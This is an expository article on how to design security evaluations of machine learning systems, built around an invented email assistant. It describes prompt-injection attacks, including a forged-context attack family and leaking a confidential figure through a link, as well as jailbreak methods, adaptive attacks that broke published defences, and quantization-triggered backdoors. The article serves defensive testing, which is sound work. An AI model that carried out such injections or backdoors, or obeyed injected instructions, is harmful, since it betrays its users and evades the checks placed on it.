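# Choosing which combinations of models, attacks and settings to test in machine learning security evaluations

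## What a security evaluation varies, and why it cannot test everything

A security evaluation of a machine learning system is a set of trials in which testers attack the system and record when the attacks work. The system may be a classifier that separates malware from harmless files, or a language model that reads someone's mail and acts on it. Testers must choose which models to attack, which attacks to use and which settings to test. The possible combinations multiply, so nearly every evaluation leaves most of them untried. Choosing which ones to run is a design problem that *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) traces from the crop experiments of the 1920s to the software testers who took it up in the 1980s.

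### Threat models and kinds of attack

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the common vocabulary for threat models. An attacker may want to break availability (users can no longer rely on the service), integrity (the output serves the attacker) or privacy (data or details of the model leak out). The taxonomy adds misuse for generative models. An attacker's capabilities range from controlling part of the training data to only sending queries. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker has little or none.

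The taxonomy lists three main classes of attack against classifiers and other predictive models. Evasion attacks change an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output, for example by altering a stop sign so that it is classified as a speed limit sign. Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training data or tampers with the model's parameters. Privacy attacks extract information from a trained model, such as whether its training data included a certain person's record.

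Language models add two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass the model's safety restrictions, and the person typing it is usually the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an incoming email, hoping the model will follow them.

The usual measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Deciding what counts as a success takes some care. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 people tried to inject instructions into a simulated email assistant. A submission succeeded only if the attacker's email reached the model, the defence failed to flag it, and the model then called the email-sending tool with the right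 arguments. Of 208,095 distinct prompts, about 29,000 triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 did so undetected. Counting flagged attacks as successes would therefore make the success count nearly ten times higher.

An attack success rate depends on the whole test setup, not only on the attack. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, treats every result as a joint measurement of the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge that labels the outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that harm rates can likewise change with the procedure or the scoring rule, even when the model stays the same. Risk also depends on deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes it to the combination of a model with its prompts, data sources,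 tools, delegated authority and human oversight, so two products built on one model can differ greatly in security. Because results depend on all these conditions, *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against comparing success rates across studies with different threat models, attack budgets and protocols.

### Counting the combinations: an email assistant

A factor is anything that an evaluation can vary, and a value is one of the options for a factor. (Statisticians call a value a "level"; Kacker and colleagues call it a "test setting".) A configuration has one value for every factor, and it is what the testers run. A factor that they don't vary still has a value, and the results apply only to that value. For example, testers who never turn memory on learn nothing about failures that depend on it.

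The running example is an invented email assistant. *AttackEval* (2026) uses an email assistant as its victim system because companies commonly deploy language models this way, and the contest described above also used one. The invented assistant reads its user's mail, opens shared documents and web pages that the mail links to, and answers questions about them. The attacker wants a confidential figure from the mailbox and can put text in front of the assistant, but has no direct access to the model. The evaluation has six factors.

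The attack family takes four values: a plain instruction, an obfuscated instruction, social engineering (the injected text passes for ordinary business mail), and forged context (it imitates the start of a new request from the user). The models are A, B and C. The entry point is an email, a shared document or a web page. The defence is none, an input filter that screens incoming text, or a tool-call policy that checks each of the assistant's actions against what the user asked for. Memory, which carries notes from one session to the next, is off or on. Outgoing actions are read-only or can-send. Even a read-only assistant can leak the figure if it puts it inside a link in its answer and the user clicks the link.

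The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of values:

4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432.

A configuration sets the values of many factors, but most failures do not depend on all of them. They often depend on a t-way combination, meaning particular values of t factors occurring together. For example, "memory on, can-send" is a pair (t = 2), and "shared document, memory on, can-send" is a triple (t = 3). We can count each combination exactly once by going down the list of factors and combining each one only with the factors below it.

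| Factor | Values | Pairs with one factor below | Triples with two factors below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack family | 4 | 4 × (3+3+3+2+2) = 52 | 4 × 67 = 268 |
| Model | 3 | 3 × (3+3+2+2) = 30 | 3 × 37 = 111 |
| Entry point | 3 | 3 × (3+2+2) = 21 | 3 × 16 = 48 |
| Defence | 3 | 3 × (2+2) = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | none |
| Outgoing actions | 2 | none | none |
| Total | | 119 | 439 |

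The multipliers in the last column come from the column before it. The five factors listed below attack family form 30 + 21 + 12 + 4 = 67 pairs among themselves, and each pair can occur with any of the four attack families.

Suppose the evaluation also tests the model with its weights at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. This triples the number of configurations, from 432 to 1,296, but the number of pairs grows far more slowly. Each of the three new values pairs with each of the 17 existing values, which adds 51 pairs to the existing 119, for a total of 170. Each new value also forms a triple with each of the 119 existing pairs, which raises the number of triples from 439 to 439 + 3 × 119 = 796. Because pairs and triples grow more slowly than configurations, a small set of configurations can include every pair, or every triple, at least once. Such a set is called a covering array.

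At 100 attempts per configuration, 432 configurations require 43,200 attempts, and adding the seventh factor raises that to 129,600. Testing adaptive attacks takes more work than this count shows. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, so a new defence requires new attacks as well as new runs.

The number of combinations also grows quickly in published evaluations. The main phase of the email contest crossed four retrieval scenarios with five defences and two models, making 40 sub-levels, which received 370,724 submissions. Hong and colleagues tested 11 models, 21 attack settings and 10 defence settings (counting "no attack" and "no defence" as settings). That would make 2,310 combinations, but some attacks and defences need access to a model's internals, which hosted models do not provide. This left 6 × 17 × 6 = 612 combinations for the six hosted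 models and 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,050 for the five open ones, or 1,662 in all, each run on 100 prompts. Even this very large study covered only 11 of the 163 models that its software supports, in single-turn exchanges under largely fixed generation settings. Ordinary software has the same problem. Simos, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combinatorial Security Testing Course* that a system with 34 on-off switches has 1.7 × 10^10 possible settings.

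### Two meanings of "interaction"

People who worry about untested combinations often say that factors "interact". The word has two meanings, and they lead to different experiments.

To a statistician, factors interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Take model A and a fixed set of attacks, and suppose that the success rates come out like this:

| | Read-only | Can-send |
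|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 10% | 30% |
| Memory on | 20% | 60% |

Memory alone adds 10 percentage points to the 10% baseline and sending alone adds 20, so without an interaction both together should give 10 + 10 + 20 = 40%. The observed rate is 60%, so the interaction effect is 20 percentage points. However, this effect depends on the scale. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because memory doubles the rate in both columns and sending triples it in both rows. Epidemiologists have long had this problem, and their reporting guideline, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, notes that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular mechanism.

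To a software tester, an interaction is the set of values itself. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023), for example, defines a t-way interaction as a set of t factors, each with one of its levels, and the worry is that some such set sets off a fault. Simos and colleagues give the example of a database operation that fails when a person's age is over 100 and the zip code is 5001. The clearer name for this is a combination failure, one that occurs only when particular values of several factors occur together. In the email assistant it might look like this:

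| | Read-only | Can-send |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 0% | 0% |
| Memory on | 0% | 30% |

An injected instruction might do nothing when the assistant first reads it, stay in memory, and take effect in a later session in which the assistant is allowed to send mail. Someone who starts from "memory off, read-only" and changes one setting at a time would test the starting setup, memory alone and sending mail alone, see the attack fail all three times, and stop. Backdoor poisoning of a classifier also requires a combination by design. The attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later puts it into an input, and neither step works without the other.

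A failure that requires a combination is also a departure from additivity, but the reverse is not always true. The table with three zeros departs from additivity by 30 points. The table before it also departs from additivity, but every cell contains successful attacks, so no combination is needed for a failure. Medical researchers make much the same distinction. *Testing for Mechanistic Interactions in Long-Term Follow-Up Studies* separates statistical interaction from mechanistic interaction, in which two factors take part in one causal mechanism. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* describes a form of interaction in which some individuals have the outcome only if both exposures are present.

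Measuring the 20-point interaction effect and finding the combination failure call for different test plans. Measuring the effect means comparing four noisy rates. With 50 attempts per cell, the margin of error is about 23 points either way, which is larger than the effect itself; with 300 attempts per cell, it falls below 10 points. Finding the failure takes far fewer attempts once the right values are combined, since ten attempts at a 30% success rate have a 97% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). But nobody knows in advance which values those are. A plan for measuring effects therefore repeats a balanced set of configurations, while a plan for finding failures tries as many different combinations as it can. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), from the manual of a statistics program, recommends covering arrays where a run typically passes or fails deterministically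 and a repeat would be wasteful. A language model that samples its answers is not deterministic, so even a search for failures needs some repeats. Configurations with no observed successes also need repeats, because zero successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

### Average risk and worst case

The choice of combinations also depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure the system's average risk over its likely use or how badly it can fail when an attacker looks for the weakest point. If p(c) is the attack success rate in configuration c, and w(c) is the share of expected attacks that meet that configuration, the average risk is the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all configurations. The worst case is the largest p(c) among the configurations the threat model allows.

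In the combination failure described earlier, if 5% of attacks meet an assistant with memory on and sending allowed, the average success rate is 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%, and the worst case is 30%. An evaluator who ran the four settings equally often and averaged the results would report 7.5%, which is neither the average success rate in use nor the worst case. Plain averages over a table of results are common, but they implicitly assume that every row is equally likely in use.

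Average risk is hard to estimate because the weights are hard to determine. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in every one. The first pitfall on their list is sampling bias, which occurs when the data do not represent the real problem well enough. They say that sampling from the true distribution is often extremely difficult and sometimes impossible, and suggest building several estimates of it and analysing each separately. For the assistant, that would mean finding out, or openly guessing, how many users turn memory on and what sort of hostile mail arrives.

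Testing the worst case doesn't require weighting the test cases, but it does require a capable attacker. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests, despite their very strong assumptions, as a way to see how a system holds up against worst-case adversaries. Abdelnabi and colleagues accordingly told their contestants how each defence worked and how the assistant retrieved mail, let them fail without penalty, and paid more for harder sub-levels. They withheld only details such as the system prompt and the exact names of the tools. The successful submissions show what a determined person can do under those rules, but the success rate doesn't indicate the risk to an ordinary mailbox.

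How strongly a single result counts as evidence also depends on which of the two questions is being tested. Kaur calculates that when 520 prompts are used to decide whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run with no failures is 1.4 times as strong evidence as a run with exactly one. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles it, while a run with no failures provides almost no evidence.

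An evaluator measuring average risk would put most of the attempts into the settings that most users have, and could leave out a rare one with little effect on the result. An evaluator looking for the worst case would seek out the rare setting if there were reason to think it weak, and would leave out settings that nobody will ship, such as an assistant with no defence, except as a baseline. Many real questions combine the two aims, because attacker and defender control different factors. The attacker picks the attack family and the entry point, while the company and its users choose the model, the defence, and the memory and sending settings. It then makes sense to take the risk from the strongest attack in each deployed setting and average it over the settings, weighted by how many people use each.

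## Choosing the models and the attacks

The choice of models depends on the claim the evaluation has to support. A company about to ship the email assistant with model A needs results for model A, and results for ten other models cannot replace them. A researcher making a claim about open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in general needs a sample of them and a reason for choosing that sample.

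### When only the deployed model matters

An evaluation has to specify the exact version of each model it tests, because attack success rates can differ widely between versions. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, put a secret key into a model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against a later one. Success rates against two packagings of CodeLlama 7B, a downloadable model, differed by about one percentage point at full numerical precision, but at 4-bit precision they were 15.5% and 58.2%. The team also reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences. In 53 of them, the description of the model was too vague to identify the version, and none of the 53 discussed the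 problem.

Testers often cannot look inside the deployed model, so they study an open-weight model in its place. Evertz and colleagues found that researchers in 34 of the 72 papers extended results from particular models to other models, or to whole classes of models, without enough evidence. Testers can still use a stand-in to build attacks, as long as they then run those attacks on the real target. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, did this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes it comply with a harmful request. The strings they built on Llama-2 worked 9% of the time on Llama-2 and 17% of the time on GPT-4, a rate that nobody could have worked out from the Llama-2 result.

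### When a sample supports a claim about a class

Downey-Webb and colleagues tested four models, all now old: Phi-2, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They chose models that differed in size, access (open weights or hosted) and development approach. A varied sample is good for finding failures, but testers can't use this one to tell which property causes them, because the two hosted models are also the two largest and the only two from OpenAI. Testing the effect of size requires two sizes from one family with the same training and access, while testing the effect of safety training requires the same model with and without it.

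Larger samples have this problem too. Across the 16 attacks that need no access to a model's internals, Hong and colleagues measured an average success rate of 26.5% on six hosted models and 36.8% on five open-weight ones. They do not attribute the gap to access, because the two groups also differ in scale, safety training and the provider's serving policy.

The number of models tested also limits what testers can claim about a class. If only 55% of the models in a class were breakable, testers who drew five at random would still break all five about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Breaking five out of five therefore supports the claim that more than about half of the class is breakable, but not that all of it is. To support a claim of more than 90% at the same confidence level, they would have to break 29 models out of 29. Real samples provide weaker evidence because testers tend to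 pick popular models, and models from one provider share data and methods. Breaking a single model is enough only to show that not every model in the class resists the attack.

Comparing models also requires running the same attacks on each of them. Downey-Webb and colleagues left several cells of their main table blank, either because of cost or because an attack targeted one model, and they reported the results of transferred attacks separately. The table below combines both sets of results for three of the models. (GPT-3.5 has no AutoDAN result and two conflicting GCG results, 0.5% and 15.5%.) AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one language model writes attacks while others score and refine them.

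| Attack success rate (%) | Human-written | AutoDAN | GCG | TAP | Published average | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 (transferred) | 9.5 (transferred) | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 (transferred) | 9.5 (transferred) | 3.5 | 8.4 |

GPT-4 looks twice as safe as Phi-2 on the published averages, but slightly less safe when all four attacks are included. Even the full table is weak evidence for a ranking, because the rates come from an automated judge that agreed with human labels only 72% of the time.

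A model can also appear safe because it is too weak to follow the attack. Hong and colleagues sent each harmful request once in plain form and once rewritten by each attack. The open-weight model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but to 24.8% of the rewritten ones, on average. In matched cases, models that answered a direct question failed to decode the same question when it was written as code, reversed text or a picture made of characters. Any comparison across models of different ability should therefore include the plain request as a baseline.

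### Classical models

With classical models, architecture, data and training can determine whether an attack works at all. Many evasion attacks use the gradient. They calculate how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's output, then move the input in the most useful direction. This suits neural networks, but a decision tree splits its inputs at thresholds, so most small changes leave its output the same and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack on the tree therefore fails, while a simple search that tries values on either side of each threshold may succeed quickly. A tester who ran only the gradient attack would wrongly conclude that the tree was safer than the neural network.

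A model may learn a shortcut from its training data that an attacker can exploit. Arp and colleagues describe an intrusion detector whose training attacks come mostly from one region of the network. The detector may learn to recognise that range of addresses instead of the attacks. An intruder could then evade it by connecting from elsewhere, which would not work against a detector that had learned real attack patterns. The feasibility of poisoning also depends on the data, since an outsider can add examples to a dataset scraped from the web far more easily than to one that a company collects itself. Two models with the same architecture but different training data should therefore count as two values of the model factor.

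Overfitting, where a model fits its training examples much better than new ones, makes some privacy attacks easier. Take an attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the training data, and who guesses "yes" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Suppose that half the records really were in it. If the model is right on 100% of its training records and 80% of new ones, the attacker's guesses are right

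½ × 100% + ½ × 20% = 60%

of the time. If the model is right on 98% of new records, the figure falls to 51%, barely better than a coin toss. Stronger attacks use the model's confidence as well, so a small gap in accuracy does not prove that the model leaks nothing. But an evaluation that includes only well-fitted models will make this attack look harmless.

For a classical system, the sample should include each architecture the team might deploy, trained on the data it would really use, and at least one deliberately simple model. Arp and colleagues recommend simple baselines because no learning algorithm is best at everything, and because needless complexity raises the risk of overfitting and enlarges the attack surface.

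### From a threat model to a list of attacks

The threat model rules out some attacks before testing begins. The email assistant's attacker has no white-box access, which excludes gradient attacks on the model itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's outputs and their probabilities from those who see only the final output. The threat model must also specify whether the attacker can open an account with the same assistant and practice on it. An attacker with an account can try thousands of versions of an email and keep the best, while one without an account has to send an email untested and may never learn what happened.

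The number of attempts an attacker gets changes the result so much that testers should either vary it or fix it and report it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker as a session, a series of attempts in which each can build on the response to the last, and measures the share of attackers who never get through. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.99^50) and a 98% chance in 392.

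A jailbreak can therefore seem effective just because it was tried many times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent each of the 160 harmful requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it justifies including repeated, unaltered requests in any list of jailbreaks.

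Within these limits, the list should contain at least one strong attack for each weakness that attacks exploit. Ten variants of one attack mostly measure the same weakness and give it ten times the weight in an average. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selected its attacks in roughly this way. After a trial on six models, it kept five attacks, a minimal set of effective ones from each subcategory. It dropped attacks that give the model a fixed persona because they did worse than the baseline on the more advanced models.

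Results from the same trial show that an attack's average success rate is a poor guide to its strength on a particular model. Across the six models, the Adaptive attack succeeded 59% of the time on average and the GPTFuzzer attack 49%. But on one model Adaptive succeeded only 2% of the time and GPTFuzzer 39%, and on another the rates were 9% and 34%. An evaluator who used only Adaptive would have judged both models much safer than they were. Using the better of the two attacks on each model raises the average success rate to 69.5%.

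Attacks with different names can work in similar ways. Of the 16 attacks that Hong and colleagues ran on hosted models, five disguise the text of the request: CodeChameleon, CodeAttack, FlipAttack, ArtPrompt and a multilingual attack. A tester who picked these five would mostly be testing one idea. Conclusions about a group of attacks can also depend on a single member. On hosted models, the disguising attacks were 2.3 percentage points ahead, but fell 1.7 points behind when CodeChameleon was excluded. On open-weight models, attacks that use a language model to search for prompts went from 3.9 points ahead to 2.0 points behind when GPTFuzzer was excluded.

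One name can also cover several different attacks. ABJAttack uses an assistant model to write its prompts, and when Hong and colleagues changed only the assistant, its success rate against the model Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61%. The attack succeeded on 44 of 100 requests with GPT-4o mini as the assistant and on 42 with GPT-5.2, but only 18 requests were in both sets. That is about the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated attacks with these success rates (0.44 × 0.42 × 100 ≈ 18). An attacker who could use all four assistants tested would have succeeded on 88 of the 100 requests. Comparing which requests two attacks succeed on is therefore a better test for duplicates than comparing their names or success rates.

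### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and is easy for others to repeat. But Pfister and colleagues point out that many of the attacks in public benchmarks do not adapt to the defence and that model providers easily block them, so the results are too optimistic. Nasr and colleagues add that developers often build defences from examples of known attacks. A good score may then show only that the defence recognises those examples, while a real attacker will use different attacks.

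In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs to image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues (2019) then published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide that told evaluators to state a threat model and design attacks for the defence at hand. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke a series of defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. In the same year Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, an ensemble of different attacks that need no tuning by hand. An input counts as broken if any attack in the ensemble succeeds, so a defence that stops only one of them gains little. RobustBench, a standardised benchmark, followed soon after.

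That approach worked because gradient methods needed little compute and broke image classifiers more reliably than any person could. According to Nasr and colleagues, nothing as reliable exists for language models. Automated attacks on them are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people routinely do better. As a result, many developers have gone back to testing their defences on old lists of prompts or with generic attacks that use little compute.

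Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks all repeat the same four steps: propose prompts, score them against the defended system, select the best, and update the search. One version uses gradients, another uses reinforcement learning, and a third uses a genetic algorithm in which a language model writes the variations. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they assumed a large computing budget.

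Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two defences that change the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but the adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Including a description of the defence in the search also helped. Against a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description and 95% of the time with a full one.

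These numbers show that the defences fail, but not how they rank. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used, and they warn that the results are not necessarily comparable across defences. The contest results also need careful reading, because they compare the combined success of hundreds of people with that of one program. On a selected subset of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

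Later work mostly agrees. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. One of its examples is Circuit Breakers, a training method designed to stop harmful outputs. Two other researchers changed three things about an attack from the method's original evaluation and then broke the defence with a 100% success rate. Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% against it with a different attack.

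Two papers from mid-2026 report defences that held up against adaptive attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proven rule about which sources of text may authorise an action with a second defence whose strength can only be measured. The second defence stopped 94% of injected instructions on a fixed list and weakened only modestly under adaptive attack. All 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action failed, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, so the evidence for the rule is mainly the proof. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which describes its results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed, tested a defence that sits outside the model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before adaptation and 2.6% after it, with a reported sample size of three. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the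 original attack, so adapting should not lower the rate. The drop suggests either noise or a weak search, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a better attacker.

### How two public evaluations chose their grids

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to test many jailbreak methods on many models under the same conditions. PromptSecurity is the platform that Hong and colleagues built for their review, and it records the full setup behind every result, down to the judge's settings. Hong and colleagues summarise the two designs as follows, not counting "no attack" and "no defence":

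| | HarmBench | PromptSecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 32 | 11 |
| Attacks | 18 | 20 |
| Defences | 1 | 9 |
| Judges | 1 | 3 |
| Sources of prompts | 1 | 3 |
| Varied together | models and attacks | models, attacks, defences, judges and prompt sources |

HarmBench has nearly three times as many models as PromptSecurity, so it is better suited to testing how widely an attack works. Its grid has at most 32 × 18 = 576 pairs of model and attack. But it has only one defence and one judge, so it cannot show whether the attacks would rank the same with a different defence or judge. PromptSecurity varies both, but it has only five or six models in each access group, too few for firm claims about either group.

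Hong and colleagues picked attacks and defences that work across many models, and preferred those with public code. They left out methods aimed at one model or provider, methods that need a specially trained assistant model, and conversations of more than one turn, which the platform does not support. These rules make it possible to fill the whole grid, but they also remove the attacks that a determined attacker would consider first, namely those built for the particular target and those that work gradually over several turns. Some of the remaining attacks adapt to some extent, because they search for prompts by querying the defended model, but nobody redesigned them for each defence.

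The choice of prompts also affects the numbers. Half of the 100 requests are ones that models often answer even without an attack, so they are harder to defend against. Models usually refuse the other half, which makes it harder for attacks to succeed. This mixture is a sensible way to reveal differences, but the average of 26.5% is specific to it and is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use.

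The grid is good at showing how unevenly attacks work. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 4.7% of attacked requests on average, but to 41.8% of those that used GPTFuzzer. Among the 16 attacks that ran on all 11 models, the highest success rate on each model came from one of three: GPTFuzzer on six models, CodeChameleon on three, and DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, on two. Running only those three would have given the same worst-case results, but testers had to run the others to identify them, and a new model might be weak against a different attack. A full grid on a few models is therefore a reasonable way to choose a shorter list of attacks for later tests, provided testers repeat the full grid from time to time.

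Recording how answers were judged mattered as much as recording the attack. Hong and colleagues took saved answers from ABJAttack and had HarmBench's automated judge label them twice. The judge labelled 83% to 94% of the answers harmful, depending on the assistant model, when it saw the attack prompt beside each answer, but 3% to 18% when it saw the original request instead.

### Equal treatment or tuned attacks

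A grid like PromptSecurity's uses the same attacks on every model and defence, while Nasr and colleagues fit the attack to the defence. Each approach helps prevent an error that the other allows.

Testers need to treat attacks and models equally to compare them fairly. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack drew 392 answers to each request, under 49 different settings, and an automated scorer picked the most promising one, while GCG got only one answer per request. The two rates measure different things, as if a medical trial compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The high rates came from combining many tries with settings that make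 answers more varied. Similarly, if testers try harder on one model than on another, the difference in results may reflect only the difference in effort.

The same applies to the judge, and here even identical treatment may not be enough. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

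TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, the judge's true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 30%, so the measured success rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. The researchers therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each attack.

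The case for tuning attacks to each defence is that the same attack doesn't test every defence equally hard. A defence trained on a well-known list of prompts has an advantage on that list, but loses it against a real attacker. Most of the 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues had published attack success rates near zero. Ranking them by those rates would have been fair but useless, since adaptive attacks broke nearly all of them. Real attackers also work on one system until they break it, rather than spreading their effort evenly over a grid.

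Testers can avoid much of the conflict by giving the attacker the same opportunity in every configuration instead of using the same attack. Every configuration gets the same starting prompts, knowledge of the defence, number of queries or hours of human effort, and judge, and the attacker may do anything within those limits. Testers can publish the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries so that readers can compare configurations at each budget. They should also run a small fixed set of attacks on every configuration as a control, to show how much tuning the attacks raised the success rate.

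Even with equal budgets, a search may make slow progress against a filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed", and that filter will look strong until someone finds a better search method. So comparing two defences that both survived always gives weaker evidence than a successful attack on either. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust.

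For the email assistant, suppose the company plans to ship model A, is considering B as a cheaper replacement, and keeps C, an open-weight model, as a fallback. The results will support decisions about these three models, but not claims about open-weight models in general. Each of the four attack families needs a strong representative, chosen in a short trial on all three models. If the testers tune each representative separately for every pairing of model and defence, they need 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tuned attacks. At 500 queries each, this adds 18,000 queries to the 43,200 attempts for the full grid. Tuning on model A alone and reusing the results on B and C cuts this to 12 tuned attacks and 6,000 queries, but it favours B and C because the attacks weren't tuned against them. The testers can check the size of this bias by retuning two or three of the attacks on model B. If the success rate rises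 sharply, they should tune all 36.

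## Choosing the deployment settings and defences

Numerical precision greatly affected how the two packagings of CodeLlama compared, and many other deployment settings can also change a result. Testers need a few representative values of each setting.

### A catalogue of settings

Two deployment options can be treated as one if an attack would have to take the same steps against both. For instance, testing an assistant that sends mail through one provider usually covers an assistant that uses another. Of the remaining options, the most useful to test are the one that will ship and the one that most helps the attacker.

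The system prompt is the developer's standing set of instructions, which the model reads before anything the user writes. It may tell the model what to keep confidential and whether to obey instructions found in mail. Testers can compare the shipped prompt with a version that lacks the security rules, to see how much protection the rules provide, and with a version that words them differently, to see whether the result depends on the phrasing. (The next section covers a factorial study of system and user prompts.)

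Tools and permissions determine what a hijacked model can do. Testing only the narrowest and widest sets of permissions that any user has will often be enough to represent those in between. However, a tool that opens a new route out of the system, such as one that fetches web addresses, needs to be tested as a separate setting.

Memory lets an attack start in one session and finish in another. The obvious settings to test are off and on, but a test with memory on has to run for at least two sessions, or it only repeats the test with memory off.

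Retrieval is the search step that picks which emails or documents the model reads for a given question. An injected instruction has no effect if the search never picks it. Testers can measure the worst case by making sure the attacker's text always reaches the model, but to measure average risk they should place the text in a mailbox of realistic size and let the search run normally.

Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. More variety helps an attacker who can try many times. The temperatures to test are the one the product ships with and, if users can change it, the highest they can set. At temperature zero, repeated attempts mostly produce the same answer, so they add little evidence.

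Fine-tuning, which is further training on a company's own data, changes the model's weights and can weaken its learned refusals, so the tuned model needs its own tests. If customers can tune the model themselves, testers should include one version tuned on ordinary data and one tuned on the worst data the service accepts.

The software around the model shortens long inputs, parses the model's output, runs its tool calls and displays its answers, so it can affect whether an attack works. For instance, an attack that leaks data through a link works only if the mail program makes the link clickable. Testers should use the release build of this software. Where the software could be either strict or lenient, for example about badly formatted tool calls, they should test both settings.

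Filters screen what enters or leaves the model, usually with an adjustable threshold. The basic settings to test are "off" and the shipped threshold. A stricter threshold is worth testing only if the company would accept having more legitimate mail blocked.

### Numerical precision

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Companies often check the original model and then ship a quantized one. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) studied models deliberately built to pass that check and misbehave after quantization. In its tests, the translation models never confused friendly forces with hostile ones at full precision, but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantization.

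A check at full precision cannot rule this out, because many different full-precision models round to the same quantized model, and it cannot behave like all of them. Dardini and colleagues also found that the behaviour survived some quantization methods better than others, and that this depended on the model as well as the number of bits. Recording only "4-bit" is therefore too vague, and testers should record the quantization method and the exact file. The texts in the translation tests were synthetic, which may have made the behaviour easier to plant. The risk is also lower for a company that quantizes a model from a source it trusts, but testing the file that will be deployed is a simple precaution.

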